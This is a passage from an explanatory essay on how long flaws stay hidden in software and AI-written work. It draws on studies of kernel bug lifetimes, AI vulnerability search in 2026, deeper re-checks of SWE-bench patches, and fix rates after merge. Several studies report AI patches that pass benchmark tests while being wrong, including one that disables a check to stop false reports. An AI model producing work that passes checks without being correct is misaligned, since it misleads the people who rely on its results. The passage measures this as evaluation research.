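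Qu's larger collection looks much more like a mix of rates. The table compares it with a single rate for all bugs, set to match the mean, and with a gamma mix of rates, set to match the median of 0.7 years.

| Bugs lasting longer than | Qu's kernel bugs | One rate for all bugs | Gamma mix (a = 1, b = 0.7 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 43% | 62% | 41% |
| 5 years | 13.5% | 9% | 12% |
| 10 years | 4.2% | 0.9% | 6.5% |

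The gamma mix is much closer, though it predicts too many bugs older than ten years. Truncation would have that effect, since much of the kernel's code is less than ten years old. Some of the variation comes from the bugs themselves. Race conditions, which appear only when two operations happen with unlucky timing, lasted 5.1 years on average, compared with 2.2 years for errors in which a program follows an empty pointer. Some also comes from how hard people looked. Bugs in drivers for the CAN bus, a network used mainly in vehicles, lasted 4.2 years on average, while those in BPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, lasted 1.1. Qu suggests that the CAN drivers get less testing and that automated tools target BPF.

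A flaw's age is a poor guide to how serious it is. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* examined 6,464 kernel CVEs and found almost no association between official severity scores and the time until a fix. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that surviving for decades doesn't show that a defect is complex, important or exploitable.

If flaws run out, discoveries in old code should also slow down, but the evidence is mixed. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) summarizes a study of the OpenBSD operating system by Ozment and Schechter, who found that reports of vulnerabilities in the original code became less frequent over 7.5 years, although the median lifetime of a vulnerability was at least 2.6 years. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and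 also found fewer vulnerabilities with age. But Rescorla found a roughly steady rate of discovery in two widely used web servers, which suggests there were too many flaws for searching to reduce the supply noticeably. A falling rate could also mean that people stopped looking.

Average lifetimes raise the same difficulty. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of vulnerabilities at repair rose by 43 days a year. They thought it more likely that developers kept adding flaws as fast as before while the code grew older than that developers were adding fewer flaws and working through the old ones. Their reason was that the distribution of ages kept its shape as the average rose. In Chromium, however, the code aged faster than the vulnerabilities did, so some of its oldest parts may have become safer.

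### What AI search changed in 2026

In the 100-flaw example, three hours of human checking left 17 subtle flaws, each needing another 20 hours on average to find. Suppose an AI tool then searches the same report and finds each subtle flaw at a rate of 1 per hour, so that it finds 16 of the 17 in three hours. If people had been using the report for years, all of those flaws would be old, and the average age of newly found flaws would rise sharply. But any flaw introduced from then on would be found much sooner.

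Alexopoulos and colleagues looked for this pattern after *fuzzing*, which tests a program with generated inputs until it fails, came into wide use around 2016. They expected average lifetimes to rise for a while as fuzzing uncovered very old bugs, and then to fall as it caught new ones quickly. Fuzzing mainly finds memory errors, so lifetimes for those should have diverged from lifetimes for other flaws. In the Linux kernel they didn't, at least up to 2020. One reason may be that fuzzing kept improving, and each improvement uncovered more old flaws before the expected fall could begin. In the kernel's USB drivers, for example, researchers found batches of flaws in 2017 and 2019, and then more with another new method. The data also left out most of the thousands of bugs that fuzzing found, because few of them received CVE numbers.

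The rise of AI search in 2026 was much more visible. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Among flaws of known age, people reported severe ones that were at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often between July and October 2026 as in 2025. Most of that increase followed the overall rise in reports, but the share of old bugs also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. Lbath and colleagues know the age of most kernel bugs but of only 2–3% of the others, so the pattern may not hold for software in general.

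These figures resemble the first half of the pattern Alexopoulos and colleagues expected from fuzzing. The second half, a fall in lifetimes as old flaws run out, had not begun by October, when the number of records was still growing. How much of the surge is due to AI is also uncertain. Only 2.4–2.8% of the 2026 records credit an AI system, although the true share must be higher because most records don't mention any tool.

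*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) has better evidence of cause. In April 2026, Anthropic gave twelve organizations, including itself, official access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and IBM announced in May that it had joined. Chinese firms could not get the model. Mosk compared the two groups before and after the launch and found that the firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they published, relative to the Chinese firms. The firms with access fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

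The program also changed where outside researchers looked for flaws. These researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, did not have the model. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. The program could therefore change how long flaws take to surface even at companies that don't use AI to search their own code.

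Anthropic chose the firms, and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, so the comparison isn't an experiment. Mosk found no sign that those rules changed around the launch, and a placebo test that set the launch date one year earlier showed no effect. The study measures published flaws, not how many exist or when each one entered the code, so it shows that access raised the rate of discovery but not how much detection times fell.

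For the firms, the probability that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when it became public fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms. Mosk takes this to mean that the firms were finding flaws before attackers did. But the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to large non-Chinese firms, so the probability fell partly because the total number of published flaws rose.

Even among AI systems, the number of flaws found depends greatly on which system does the searching. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tested seven models on the same twelve parts of the Windows kernel. The best found 116 distinct bugs, the next best 56, and the weakest 4. The number of functions a model inspected was not strongly related to the number of bugs it found. The amount of code inspected is therefore a poor measure of inspection depth if the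 checker doesn't recognize what is wrong.

The search doesn't always require a company's most powerful model. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) report in *HoF-Bench* that an AI analyzer from the security company AISLE has received credit for more than 280 CVEs in 78 mature projects, including OpenSSL and the download tool curl. They built a test from 95 of these flaws to see how well smaller and cheaper models could find them again, but those models are told which files to examine, which removes much of the work of a real search.

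Calendar time is a poor basis for comparing flaws from different years. A flaw that entered a popular project in 2012 was exposed to human review at first, then fuzzing, and then AI search. A flaw that enters now, whether a person or an AI wrote the code, may be exposed to all three in its first week, so it could surface sooner without being easier to find.

Earlier detection also doesn't guarantee earlier repair. Lbath and colleagues sampled reports sent to software companies through the Zero Day Initiative, a program that coordinates such disclosures. The median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days each year from 2016 to 2026. Among programs that sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, 5–26% of reports led to a fix, compared with 58–94% among programs that selected their reports carefully. The flaws in the two groups differed in age and severity, which may explain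 part of the gap. Still, a study that dates flaws by when they were fixed would miss much of the effect of using AI to search for them.

### More code and the same number of users

AI tools also increase the amount of code, which could have the opposite effect. The software blogger fffej argues that bugs surface when people run the code that contains them. If AI helps programmers write much more code, and people don't use software proportionally more, each piece of code gets less use and its bugs take longer to appear. fffej compares the bugs that nobody has run into yet to insurers' "incurred but not reported" claims, such as a car crash over Christmas that the driver reports in January. Insurers estimate these claims from past delays, but software companies' records of past delays come from a time when people wrote far less code.

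Suppose users find a certain kind of flaw at a rate proportional to how often they run the code around it. If the amount of code doubles while total use grows by 20%, the average piece of code gets 60% as much use as before. Detection rates also fall to 60% of their old values, so the mean detection time rises by two-thirds, for example from 20 months to about 33. The flaw still surfaces after the same number of runs on average. An evaluation that reports only calendar time would therefore make the flaw seem harder to find, when the code around it is just run less often.

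In practice, use is very uneven. A new feature that nobody opens adds to the total amount of code without taking users away from the rest. The argument is strongest when new code competes for the same users, for example when a company replaces one widely used tool with ten specialized ones. fffej adds that bugs in simple consumer products surface quickly because millions of people follow the same paths, while a rare configuration of business software may go untested for years. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and fffej offers no data on it.

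Flaws in rarely used code also do less damage per month while they remain hidden. Brady and colleagues show that, after random testing, a bug's expected contribution to a program's failures doesn't depend on how often its code runs, because code that runs less also gets less testing. That reasoning applies to failures that people notice. A wrong figure that nobody questions does harm every time someone uses it, and an attacker can directly target code that ordinary users never run.

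The main reply to fffej is that detection no longer has to wait for users. If users find flaws at rate u and a separate search finds them at rate s, the combined rate is u + s and the mean detection time is 1/(u + s). In the example above, users alone find a flaw at a rate of 0.03 per month, for an average wait of 33 months. Adding an AI search with a rate of 0.1 per month would cut the average wait to under eight months, well below the original 20. fffej mentions a version of this reply in a footnote, which says companies could use AI to simulate the users they lack.

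The events of 2026 support this reply for the kinds of security flaws AI finds best. But somebody has to run and pay for the search, and keeping s steady takes more searching as the amount of code grows. Mosk's results show that the effort can be very uneven, with large companies searching their own code intensively while others depend on whoever chooses to look. A small company's internal software may have few users and get little searching.

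The reply is also weaker for flaws that cause no visible failure. Mosk notes that AI finds memory errors most easily because they crash the program or set off an automatic checker, so a model can confirm its guess with almost no effort. No automatic test can confirm a missing permission check, because recognizing one requires knowing who was supposed to have access. Most of fffej's bugs are like this, since he counts any gap between what the software does and what its users expect. A simulated user can test a shop's returns page a million times without detecting that it refunds the wrong amount, unless someone has specified the right amount.

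## What longer and more expert checking finds

Inspection depth has several parts: the time spent, the checker's expertise, access to the sources behind the work, the ability to run it, and help from tools. More of one often can't make up for a lack of another. An accountant who studies a sales report all day without the invoices can't tell that someone copied a figure wrongly from one of them, but an assistant who has that invoice can see the error in a minute.

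Few studies change one part and keep the others fixed. The closest re-examine AI-written code that had already passed a benchmark's tests. Researchers check the same code more thoroughly, so any flaws they find were already there when the benchmark counted it as correct.

### Running more tests on the same code

HumanEval, once among the most widely used tests of AI programming, checked each solution to its 164 short Python tasks with about ten tests on average. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) raised the average to 764. They had ChatGPT write about 30 difficult inputs for each task, automatically altered those to produce about a thousand more, and compared each solution's output with a reference solution's. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of its solutions that had passed the original tests failed the larger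 set.

One task asked for the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's function sorted them but then converted the list to a set, which doesn't keep the order, yet it passed all the original tests. With the extra tests, two open models also scored higher than ChatGPT, which they had not done on the original tests.

Liu and colleagues then looked for much smaller sets of tests that would work almost as well, and tried several ways of choosing them.

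| Average tests per task | How the tests were chosen | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Original tests | 88.4% |
| 11.3 | To run the same branches of the code as the full set | 86.0% |
| 11.4 | To catch the same artificial bugs as the full set | 82.9% |
| 13.8 | To catch the same wrong answers from other models | 78.7% |
| 764 | Full set | 76.2% |

Running every branch of the code exposed few of the errors, because a faulty line can give the right result on most inputs. The tests that had caught other models' mistakes made up less than 2% of the full set but did nearly as well. Different models apparently make many of the same mistakes, and a checker who knows them can find most of the flaws with far less work.

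SWE-bench uses larger and more realistic tasks. An AI agent has to write a *patch*, a code change that solves a problem reported in an open-source Python project. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks screened by developers whom OpenAI hired. A patch succeeds if it passes the test files that the project's own developers changed when they fixed the problem.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, took 877 patches from three agents that had passed, and checked them in three steps:

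- They ran all of each project's tests instead of only the changed files, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed.
- They had a language model write tests that would give different results for the AI patch and the developers' fix. These showed that 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the human version.
- They examined 77 of those 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

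Based on these results, an estimated 11.0% of the accepted patches were wrong. An earlier manual check, described in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), found a similar rate, with 12.75% of 251 patches from a GPT-4 agent passing despite being wrong.

One of the wrong patches was for a mathematics library that sometimes reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The patch stopped these false reports by turning off the check in the affected mode, so the library also accepted coordinates that really were imaginary. One undecided patch concerned saving and reloading a chart. The reloaded chart lost its drawing canvas with the AI patch and kept it with the human one, but nobody had written down which behavior users needed. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the share of wrong patches would be about 31% instead of 11%. More checking can't narrow that range until someone decides what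 the software should do.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for gaps in the tests used to judge patches. It writes new tests for the code around the human fix, has a language model write wrong patches that still pass, and adds tests to catch those. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the previously accepted patches from the 30 leading agents (2,184 of 11,041). The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

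One task involved passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used only text passwords, so it passed 25 patches that would fail on a numeric password. When Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand, they classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others.

*UTBoost* (2025), an earlier attempt to strengthen the benchmark, had found much less. It added tests and corrected the program that reads the test results, which exposed 169 wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench Verified and changed 11 of 45 rankings. When Yu and colleagues ran the *UTBoost* tests on their own 11,041 patches, the tests rejected only 105, about 1%. That result alone would suggest that the original tests missed almost nothing, but a deeper check may find few new flaws because it has the same gaps as the check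 before it.

Harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. SWE-Bench Pro is harder than SWE-bench Verified, and the best agent solved 45.9% of its tasks. On a sample of 150 of those tasks, the new tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

Stricter tests can also reject good work. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found that in 53 of them, the new tests required details specific to the human fix. They corrected those tests by hand. If they had dropped the 53 tasks instead, the tests would have rejected 15% of the patches. Some of the remaining rejections may still concern behavior that nobody specified, as with the patches whose correctness Wang and colleagues could not determine. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the same problem in the original tests. Developers wrote those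 tests to check one specific change, so a valid alternative can fail them.

### What project maintainers reject

Tests check only what the code does, while a project's maintainers also know how its parts depend on each other and what will cause trouble later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

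METR adjusted that figure for how strict the maintainers were. It mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, without telling the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore score 50%. The adjustment assumes that strictness affects human and AI patches equally. Some maintainers may also have recognized the human patches, which would make the 68% too high.

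The 68% also shows how much expert verdicts vary. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to acceptable, so many rejections were probably over small points. But these don't explain the gap between the test results and the maintainers' verdicts. When METR counted any patch rated at least 80% of the way to acceptable as a success, the models still scored about half as high as they had on the tests.

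The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Many experts would call the first two errors, but not clumsy style, so not every rejection means a flaw. As models improved, the reasons for rejection changed. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many patches went from failing the tests to being rejected only for quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly on quality. Newer models may do better, and unlike human developers, the agents in the study had no chance to revise their work after a review.

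The maintainers were experts, but they had no automated tests or style checks to run because the code was in an old state. METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests, which may have made them less alert to bugs. Lijo's AI reviewer checked fewer figures when its instructions understated the error rate, but METR didn't measure whether the maintainers became less careful too.

An earlier, smaller review had similar results. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff, rather than the projects' maintainers, then reviewed 15 of its patches and considered none of them ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one also had a fault in its main function. The reviewers estimated that these four would take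 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a whole task.

The table shows how much previously accepted work failed each deeper check.

| Work that had passed | Deeper check | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's HumanEval solutions (Liu and colleagues) | 80 times as many tests | 14% |
| 877 SWE-bench patches (Wang and colleagues) | All of the projects' tests | 7.8% |
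| The same 877 patches | AI-written comparison tests and reading by hand as well | About 11% |
| 11,041 SWE-bench patches (Yu and colleagues) | Tests from *UTBoost* | 1% |
| The same 11,041 patches | Tests designed to catch plausible wrong patches | 20% |
| 265 SWE-bench patches (METR) | Review by maintainers | About half |

Only rows about the same patches can be plotted on one detection curve. The other rows differ in agents, tasks and grounds for rejection. None of the studies reports how the share of flaws found grew with minutes of checking, so they can't provide a value for κ in Lijo's model.

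Experts' work also contains latent flaws. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, which people had written as the standard of correctness. One of them, a function for checking dates, rejected December 31, 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets, and none of the original tests revealed the error.

### How far experts agree about text

Readers can't test an essay by running it, as they can with code, so checking it depends more on their time, knowledge and sources. Developers often collect ratings from people who have little of each. In the experiments reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), crowd workers received £0.30 for giving overall scores to a pair of chatbot answers and £0.60 for checking a pair for errors. Their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than a minute and a half on the scores and less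 than three minutes on the error check.

The researchers told workers checking for errors to read the request and both answers in full and to look for several types of error, including factual ones. Three minutes leaves little time to look anything up. A reader can judge within seconds whether an answer sounds confident, so workers may easily judge accuracy by tone. The researchers also collected ratings of assertiveness, and let each worker do only one type of rating so that the tasks wouldn't influence each other.

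Specialists with more time don't necessarily reach the same verdict. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They had 90 minutes for every 15 proposals, an average of six minutes per proposal, including time to write comments. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher agreed only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

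The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs, for an hour per 15 proposals, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's revised preferences with those of the pair they hadn't talked to. Overall agreement was 49%, no better than before. Agreement rose only where the researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% before discussion to 68% after. Those percentages come from 76 and 65 comparisons, so the rise could be due to chance.

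For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other experts agree with 77% of these verdicts, but they often had to combine scores from two people because no other researcher had scored both proposals. Among the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Both figures apply only to pairs chosen because one proposal seemed clearly better, and agreement on ordinary pairs is much closer to chance.

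The recorded discussions help explain why. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 6%, both had found the text confusing, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Slower reading and better access to the literature might resolve those cases, about a third of the total. But more time with the proposal wouldn't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how an experiment would turn out, or the 21% that came from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality.

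Preferring one proposal to another is different from finding a flaw, and experts may agree more often about a wrong number than about a weak idea. But if careful experts disagree about whether something is a flaw, its detection time depends on whose judgment counts. An evaluation of such work needs to report how often independent experts agree, or readers can't tell an undiscovered flaw from a difference of opinion.

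### Automatic warnings and AI reviewers

Static analysis tools read code without running it and flag anything that matches a list of suspicious patterns. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran one such tool, SonarQube, on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by AI. They compared the results from before and after each merge and found that 190 of the fixes (16%) had introduced at least one new problem flagged by the tool.

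Of the 1,190 new warnings, the great majority were "code smells", such as repeated text or overly complicated functions, which make code harder to maintain without making it wrong. Only 48 were classed as bugs, but 41 of those had the highest severity rating. Nearly half of the bugs were calls that passed the wrong number of arguments to a function, which can crash a program as soon as that line runs. A tool can spot this mistake at once, while a reviewer would have to look up the function. The study didn't include a manual check of the warnings or a comparison with human-written fixes, so it doesn't show that AI fixes are worse.

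Whether AI or human code looks worse can depend on what the tool looks for. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared 787,562 human-written functions with versions that three AI assistants wrote from the same descriptions. The AI versions had more security warnings in Python and Java, and more severe ones. In C, where programmers manage memory themselves, human code had more of the high-severity warnings. The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones.

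Improta and colleagues point out that developers built today's tools and review habits around human mistakes, so the tools and habits may be poorly suited to AI mistakes. They tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks from a set chosen because earlier code for it had triggered many warnings. The model's code triggered defect warnings on about two-thirds of the tasks and security warnings on about a third. Ordinary tasks would probably produce fewer warnings.

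AI reviewers can go beyond a fixed list of patterns, but somebody has to judge their alarms. The language model that Wang and colleagues used flagged 260 patches. If the 77 they examined were typical, about 74 of the 260 were wrong, 14 were correct, and 172 raised questions that nobody could answer from the available information. Outright false alarms were rare, but a reviewer who followed up every alarm would have spent most of the time on undecidable cases. But each alarm came with a test that showed exactly how the two versions differed, which makes checking much easier than reading two patches side by side.

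Giving a tool more information can matter more than running it longer. Wang and colleagues also tried two ordinary test generators on 133 of the patches. Neither found any differences between the AI and human versions, while the language model found differences in 56. The older tools often failed to run, and they are designed to cover as much code as possible rather than to tell two patches apart. The language model had access to both patches and the code that used them.

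The systems built by Wang, Liu and Yu and their colleagues all compare AI work with a correct human solution, which reviewers don't have in most real reviews, such as those of a new feature or a new report. The rates at which these systems find flaws therefore show what was hidden in accepted work, but not how much an AI reviewer would find in work that nobody has done before.

More time to reason also helps some AI reviewers but not others. Baig and colleagues had AI models choose between the same pairs of research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experts 48% of the time at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

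The models made some errors because they often focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Both they and the experts had been instructed not to do this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Swapping the order of two proposals could also shift a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points. A team that relies on such a reviewer should therefore test it with the proposals in both orders and with different instructions before paying for longer reasoning.

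### Estimating what every reviewer missed

When two people check the same work separately, the overlap between the flaws they find can give a rough estimate of how many they both missed. The method is called *capture-recapture*, after the way biologists count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose reviewer A finds 12 flaws in a report and reviewer B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. B found 6 of A's 12, or half. If B also found half of all the flaws in the report, then B's 10 flaws are half of the total, which must be 20. In general, the estimate is

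N = n_A · n_B / m,

where n_A and n_B are the numbers each reviewer found and m is the number they both found. Together, A and B found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain unfound. It is the same calculation as in the Mills model, with A's findings in place of planted flaws.

With so few flaws, the estimate is rough. If the reviewers had found 5 flaws in common, the estimate would be 24 flaws in total, with 7 unfound. If they had found 7 in common, it would be about 17, with 2 unfound.

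A more serious problem is that reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose the report has 40 flaws, and 20 of them are omissions that neither reviewer would notice. The two lists could be the same as before, and the estimate would still be 20, but 24 flaws would remain unfound instead of 4.

The estimate can be far too low even when each reviewer has some chance of finding every flaw. Suppose 10 of the 40 flaws are obvious, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of them. The other 30 are subtle, and the chance is 10%. On average, each reviewer finds 12 flaws, 9 obvious and 3 subtle. Both reviewers find the same 8.4 flaws on average, 8.1 obvious and 0.3 subtle. The estimate is therefore 12 × 12 / 8.4, or about 17 flaws, fewer than half of the real number. Together the reviewers find an average of 15.6 different flaws, so the estimate implies that one or two are still unfound,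 when there are about 24.

Both reviewers find the obvious flaws, so their overlap is large and each looks more thorough than they are. Flaws vary in how hard they are to spot, which is also why those left after a check take longer to find. If p_A and p_B are the reviewers' chances of finding a given flaw, and N is the total number of flaws, the expected overlap is N times the average of p_A · p_B. The formula assumes that this average equals the average of p_A times the average of p_B. When the same flaws are hard for both reviewers, the average of p_A · p_B is higher than that, so the formula underestimates N.

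Wang and colleagues' results allow us to try this on real code. The projects' own tests found 68 wrong patches. The AI-written tests, followed by reading, found an estimated 74, and both checks caught 45 of the same patches. The formula gives 68 × 74 / 45, or about 112 wrong patches. The two checks together found about 97, so they missed about 15. Including those raises the share of wrong patches from 11% to about 13%. This estimate is probably still too low, because both checks can find only flaws that some test exposes, and because it counts none of the undecided patches as wrong.

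Two copies of one AI model are an especially poor pair of reviewers for this purpose, because they are likely to find many of the same flaws and miss many of the same ones. The estimated number of remaining flaws would then be close to zero. Different models can also miss the same flaws. In Litvak's test they all missed the same seven omissions, which comparing their lists could not have revealed.

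The estimate can also be too high. If a security specialist and an accountant check the same software, they may find 12 and 10 flaws with only 2 in common. The formula then gives 60, because a small overlap raises the estimate even when the reviewers were just looking for different things. False alarms have a similar effect, since two reviewers rarely report the same one. If 2 of A's 12 flaws and 2 of B's 10 weren't real, and none of those was on both lists, the estimate should have been 10 × 8 / 6, or about 13, instead of 20. Someone therefore has to confirm the findings before comparing the lists.

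The reviewers must also finish their lists before they talk. A discussion like the one in the *TASTE* study can clear up misreadings, but it would also put flaws that only one reviewer had found on both lists. The overlap would grow, and the estimated number of remaining flaws would shrink even though no one had found a new one.

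## How soon merged AI-written code needs fixing

People find faults in a merged change by running the code, reading it and building on it. They usually fix a fault with another change, and the project's history records the dates of both. Several studies from 2026 used these histories to study how AI-written code fares after the merge. Their findings differ on whether it needs more fixing than human code, partly because the studies count different things as faults.

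### Fixes in the first 30 days

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for follow-up fixes to pull requests that five AI agents had written for popular open-source projects. In a broad first search, they counted a later pull request as a candidate fix if maintainers merged it within 30 days, its label marked it as a fix, and it edited at least one of the same files. They ignored files such as changelogs, which change with almost every merge. Of the 4,505 agent merges with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a candidate fix.

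Most of these candidates repaired something else. Two of the researchers read 50 pairs of changes to judge whether the second change fixed a fault introduced by the first, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the other pairs. Counting only such fixes, 4.5% of agent merges needed a fix within 30 days. One of the researchers rechecked 60 of the pairs that the model had counted as fixes and found that it was right about 54, so the true figure may be nearer 4.1%.

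Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent merges with human pull requests from the same set of popular projects. The human data ended on June 28, 2025, so they used that end date for both groups. By then, 74 of 2,012 agent merges (3.68%) had a verified fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 human merges (2.34%). Within projects that had both kinds, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges. At rates this low, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of percentages. The 95% confidence interval is wide (1.10 to 2.39) because only 169 merges across both groups had a verified fix.

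In both groups, half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week. A 30-day window misses most flaws that take years to surface, so this doesn't show that most flaws in merged code surface quickly. Suppose 1,000 merges contain 48 flaws that developers fix at a constant rate, after 11 days on average. Developers would fix about 45 of them within 30 days, half of those in the first week, much as in the study. Now suppose the same merges also contain 200 subtle flaws that last four years on average, like the vulnerabilities that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied. Developers would fix only four of these within 30 days, raising the total from 45 to 49 and lowering the first week's share from 50% to 48%. A study of 2,000 merges couldn't reliably tell the two situations apart, although the second has five times as many flaws.

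The higher rate for agent merges may mean that they contain more flaws or that their flaws get fixed sooner. The same agent that wrote the original change also wrote 69.6% of the verified fixes to agent merges. An agent can open a second pull request within minutes, while a human developer might include the same repair in a larger change a few weeks later. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues would not have counted that repair if the larger change wasn't labelled as a fix. They also didn't count fixes in other files or fixes made after 30 days. They applied the same rules to both groups, but those rules may have excluded a larger share of fixes in one group than in the other.

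Another possibility is that people who use agents produce more changes of every kind. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined this at one company. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within seven days of an AI-labelled pull request than after other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which a defect wouldn't cause. The difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance. The study had no data on which files each change touched, so many of the fixes it counted may have been unrelated to the earlier change.

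Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked that link. When they removed the unrelated fixes, the odds ratio rose from 1.41 for candidate fixes to 1.62 for verified ones. It should have fallen if extra activity explained their result. The two confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so the rise may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a fall.

Few features visible at the merge predicted which agent changes would need a fix. The clearest predictor was the number of *commits*, or separate rounds of edits, in the pull request. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Time under review made no significant difference. All of these pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they come from agents much weaker than those of late 2026.

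### Bug fixes over a year

From May 2025 to May 2026, Xia and Miller followed individual lines of code instead of whole pull requests. They counted a line as surviving until a later change edited or deleted it. They sorted the later changes by purpose, using file types and keywords in the descriptions, and used a language model for unclear cases.

Developers modified AI-written lines about as often as human-written ones (hazard ratio 1.11, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). However, *corrective maintenance*, which covers bug fixes, security fixes and reversals of earlier changes, was more common for AI-written lines. By 180 days after the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of AI-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones.

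Xia and Miller estimate the corrective gap at 49% with a Cox model (hazard ratio 1.49) and 46% with a Fine-Gray model (1.46), which keeps lines changed for other reasons in the count. These estimates are so close that changes made for other reasons can explain very little of the gap. The lower bounds of the confidence intervals are 1.05 and 1.02, so the data barely rule out equal rates.

The timing is more informative than in the 30-day study. Bug fixes came fastest in the first few weeks for both kinds of code. The gap opened early, and the two curves then ran roughly parallel. Xia and Miller estimated the ratio separately before and after 21 days and found no clear difference. A steady ratio fits better with AI-written code having more flaws of about the usual difficulty than with it having mainly harder-to-find flaws, because corrections would then have started slowly and caught up later.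 But flaws that take several years to surface would hardly affect the curves, which reflect only flaws that developers fixed within a year or so.

Counting lines also introduces errors. A developer who fixes a bug may rewrite several sound lines around it, which all count as corrected. If the bug was a missing check, the developer may only add lines, so none count. The result also depends on how researchers identify bug fixes. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) repeated the analysis on their own data in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* and found that the corrective gap depended on the method they used to classify changes.

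Projects vary widely around this average. To explain the differences, Xia and Miller calculated a hazard ratio for each of 177 projects and compared the ratios with six project characteristics. Only the share of pull requests merged without review was clearly related to the ratio. Each additional 10 percentage points in that share was associated with a ratio about 6% higher. Skipping review is common with AI-written code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review.

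The ratios in this part of the study cover every kind of modification, not only bug fixes, so this result may not mean that review catches flaws that would otherwise need fixing later. Developers on projects that skip review may also be quicker to rewrite whatever an agent has produced. Xia and Miller expected projects with more testing to have lower ratios, but their estimate was in the opposite direction and not statistically significant. All six characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

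The researchers also compared each project with itself from month to month. When the AI-written share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a change in the following month was a fix were about 8% higher. The increase was similar among changes made by people, so agents fixing their own code don't account for all of the extra fixes. These monthly figures don't show whether the faults were in the AI-written code.

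### Warnings that a tool could give at once

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis tools on the code before and after each of 302,579 changes that carried the signature of one of five AI assistants. They counted a warning as an issue the AI had introduced if it appeared only after the change, on a line the change had edited.

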